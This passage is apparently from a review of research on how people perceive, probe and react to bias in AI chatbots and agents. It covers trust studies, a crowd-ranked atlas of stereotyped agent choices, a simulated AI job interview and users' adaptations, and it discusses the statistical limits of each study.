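People with little trust in ChatGPT did not always avoid it, and high-stakes questions made people more careful. Of the 25 participants, 17 were reluctant to trust ChatGPT to help a doctor with an uncertain diagnosis. For a quiz with money at stake, 13 preferred search engines, books or online communities, while six chose ChatGPT, mainly for its speed. These choices were hypothetical, so they measure what people expect to do. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people with a low opinion of the AI's advice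 still followed it.

People who knew more about bias in language models trusted them less, while people with more general experience of AI trusted them more. Each gender group had only eight or nine people, so one very trusting person could noticeably change the average, and the differences between groups are weak evidence about women or non-binary people in general. Everyone had also volunteered to talk about ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited mostly through universities and social media.

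### Why searching for bias can increase trust

Trust fell after Gaba's interviews, mainly among people with a medium knowledge of bias, but it rose in a larger study. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to check whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair answers. Participants chose their own questions, held 551 conversations in total and flagged any problems. They often did not find the problems they expected. Afterwards, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy overall, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

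Gaba's interviewers gave participants stories about different genders and asked about assumptions and offence, while Tolsdorf's participants had to find the problems themselves. Gaba's paper also notes that an hour of questions about bias may have led participants to report less trust because they thought the researchers expected it.

According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, people tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still give worse career advice to women. Participants also judged chatbots by their professional tone, their speed and whether they cited sources. These may be fair reasons to trust a chatbot's performance more, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it treats groups equally.

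A few conversations without a problem are weak evidence that a chatbot has no fault. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a fault that appears in one conversation in 100. Participants in this study had about two conversations each, which gives a 98% chance (0.99 × 0.99) of missing such a fault. After two conversations without a problem, that person's estimate should fall only from 50% to 49.5%.

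Some biases would remain hidden from users even after hundreds of conversations. If a chatbot advises women to ask for a salary 10% lower than it suggests to equally qualified men, a woman may still find the advice sensible. A survey of 1,000 women could then produce no complaints about a system that disadvantages all of them. Users could discover the difference by comparing answers with one another or running a small paired audit.

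Users' reports that a system is neutral should therefore be treated with caution. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) surveyed people about a chatbot that helps voters compare political parties. It found that 9.9% of respondents thought the chatbot presented some parties somewhat more positively, and 1.6% thought it did so much more positively. No interviewee could recall a specific example of bias. The chatbot may well have been balanced, but in Fisher's experiment about half of the people who talked with a deliberately slanted chatbot did not recognise the slant.

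Perceptions of bias still matter because they affect whether people want to use a system. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduced a questionnaire on perceived bias in AI used for emotional support. People who perceived more bias trusted the AI less and saw fewer benefits in it. The paper treats perceived bias as the cause, but people who already distrust AI may also be quicker to see bias in it.

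### Which stereotypes people challenge

Researchers have to show people a difference between groups to find out what they object to about it. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 506 everyday situations in which AI agents made different choices depending on who they were pretending to be. They were partly concerned about personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which make many small decisions for their users. For example, an agent that assumes its user prefers the phone might call a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving the user with less evidence in a dispute.

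The researchers took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable options for each. The text could not mention or hint at the group they were testing. GPT-5.4 then invented 20 characters from each group, defined by race, gender or political ideology, gave them names, backgrounds and preferences, and chose an option for each character. The researchers measured bias by the demographic parity difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in how often an option was chosen. When a stranger tried the front door, GPT-5.4 chose to set off an outdoor siren instead of speaking through the doorbell for 80% of female characters and 15% of male ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

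The researchers were searching for splits, so the 506 cases don't measure how often agents behave this way. They discarded situations that showed small differences in a first trial and kept those that passed a standard test of statistical significance. If a situation failed, GPT-5.4 could write another, with up to three attempts for each pairing of an activity with race, gender or ideology. The 506 cases equal 63% of the 804 pairings, but this doesn't mean that 63% of everyday choices are biased. Even without any bias, three attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce a case for about 14% of pairings, or roughly 115.

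Most of the cases are probably not false alarms. The researchers repeated 306 of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices were in the same order in 93% and 94% of cases, respectively. But both models used characters that GPT-5.4 had invented. If GPT-5.4 had written shy non-binary characters, another model could choose privacy for them because it suited the descriptions. The repetition is therefore better evidence that the splits are stable than that the models share the same stereotypes.

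Across unrelated situations, non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, and very conservative ones preferred paper to digital services. In nearly half of the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, whereas real groups would probably vary far more.

In the second part of the study, 500 American adults made 8,010 comparisons between pairs of these 306 cases, each time choosing the case that more urgently needed a review for AI bias. The researchers told them that the cases came from simulations and did not describe real people. The table shows eight of the cases, where rank 1 is the most urgent.

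| Situation | Option | Group that chose it most | Group that chose it least | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a job interview | Join other applicants' conversation | Pacific Islander, 65% | White and Asian, 0% | 1 |
| Painful rash | Book a clinic through an app | Asian, 90% | Pacific Islander and Native American, 0% | 12 |
| Stranger at the door | Set off the siren | Women, 80% | Men, 15% | 29 |
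| Census reminder | Answer online now | All four other groups, 100% | Very conservative, 25% | 41 |
| Household tasks | Use a shared digital system | Liberal and very liberal, 100% | Very conservative, 0% | 80 |
| Name tag for a class | Make your own | Non-binary, 100% | Men, 50% | 276 |
| Fishing tournament | Visit the information tent first | Native American, 85% | Hispanic or Latino, 20% | 278 |
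| Bedtime story | Read the extra page | Very conservative, 85% | Liberal, 40% | 306 |

People gave more priority to situations with higher stakes and to cases where a whole group chose the same option. They gave the lowest priority overall to cases about gender. The size of the split did not explain the ranking well. For example, the case about household tasks had the largest possible split but ranked 80th. Larger splits got higher priority only in cases about political ideology, and even there the link was modest.

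When different people saw the same pair of cases, they chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Across thousands of comparisons, however, 70 cases ranked reliably above or below average, about four times as many as chance would produce. The ranking therefore reflects some shared judgement, but a company that asked only a few people could easily get a different list.

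Alexander and colleagues analysed 451 written explanations that 88 participants gave for their decisions. Despite the instructions, participants often read the simulated choices as claims about real groups and asked whether the claims were believable. Some objected because they thought a person's group should not have affected the choice, and others because the result contradicted what they expected of the group. But in 28 explanations, participants set a case aside because it seemed realistic.

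In the case of the stranger at the door, one participant complained that the AI made women look frightened and men self-assured. Another thought it "definitely fits" that a woman would use the siren. In a different case, male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did. One participant used a stereotype to decide whether the AI was biased, rejecting the numbers because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

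Race made people more suspicious than gender did. They mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of explanations about racial cases, compared with 7% for gender and 5% for political ideology. Several people, some out of sympathy, found it plausible that non-binary people would want privacy because they might fear discrimination. Assumptions that sound considerate can still be wrong for many of the people they describe, as some autistic users felt about advice to stay at home.

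In Wilson's hiring experiment, some people seemed to discount advice that matched a familiar prejudice, but in the atlas, familiarity sometimes made a stereotype more acceptable. Both results can be true because most Americans know that race shouldn't decide who gets a job, but have no similar rule about who would set off a siren.

Only 13 explanations, from eight people, openly used a stereotype to defend a split, so the study shows that this happens but not how common it is. Participants had to choose between two cases, so a low rank doesn't mean they approved of the stereotype. One chose the rash over the name tag because irritated skin could signal illness. The comments cover only a third of the ranked cases, and people may have come up with their reasons after choosing. A company that used such a ranking to decide what to fix could still neglect the stereotypes that most people find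 believable.

### Applicants rejected by an AI interviewer

People can also perceive bias in a decision that treats everyone alike. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States took part in a simulated job interview with a lifelike AI character on video. The interviewer looked like a Black or White man or woman, and the participants were also Black or White men or women. After about three minutes and four questions about a customer-support job, every participant received the same rejection, whatever they had said.

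Applicants whose interviewer was of another race agreed somewhat more that their ethnicity had influenced how the AI treated them, with an average rating of 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82 when the race was the same. Both figures are below the midpoint of 3, so on average people in both groups disagreed. The interviewer's appearance affected suspicion of bias, although the decision could not have depended on anyone's race.

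Ratings of how fair the outcome was followed a less expected pattern, averaging 2.92 when both race and gender matched, 2.90 when neither did, 2.64 when only gender matched, and 2.62 when only race did. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match leads to closer scrutiny. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because the effect was small and the study tested many outcomes. Each combination of race and gender had only one face, so people may also have reacted to how friendly a particular face looked.

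Matching made no difference to trust, which averaged about 5.5 out of 7 in every group. Lau and colleagues conclude that appearance affects views of fairness and bias more than it affects trust. However, people rated their trust before the rejection and gave their views of fairness and bias afterwards, which weakens the comparison. Trust might also have varied with the interviewer's appearance if the researchers had measured it again after the rejection. The participants were not applying for real jobs, and real applicants might react more strongly.

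### How people adapt

People who notice that a system works badly for them may change their behaviour. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had African American users of voice technology keep diaries of its errors. The errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was not made for them. They also changed the way they spoke so that the technology would recognise their speech.

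Bias in a voice assistant is harder to measure when users adapt to it or give up. If a company's records show that its assistant understands 95% of requests from Black and White users alike, the assistant appears to serve both groups equally well, even if some Black users had to change their accent or vocabulary to be understood and others gave up after a few failures.

Some chatbot users in Gaba's study rewrote their prompts several times or checked the answers elsewhere. Another used ChatGPT for a CV only "if I think a computer is going to look at it first". Some autistic users prefer to describe a trait rather than give their diagnosis.

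That participant's strategy fits the evidence that models prefer summaries written by models, but it could fail with a human reader. The recruiters in Surati's study treated a CV that matched the advertisement too closely as a warning sign, and one was suspicious of words in bold type. An applicant rarely knows whether a person or a program will read the CV first. Recruiters said AI-written applications were a reason to use more AI filters. Some didn't think the tools worked well, and one said they were sometimes helpful and sometimes not, "but I find myself doing it all the time".

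Other people avoid a biased system altogether. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Edwin Ip that found knowing about an algorithm's gender bias can deter qualified women from applying for a job. An audit of the applicants would miss these women. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are equally qualified, but 40 of the women expect unfair treatment and don't apply. If the employer has since corrected the algorithm and it shortlists 30% of the applicants of each gender, the demographic parity ratio is a perfect 1.0, but the shortlist has 18 women and 30 men.
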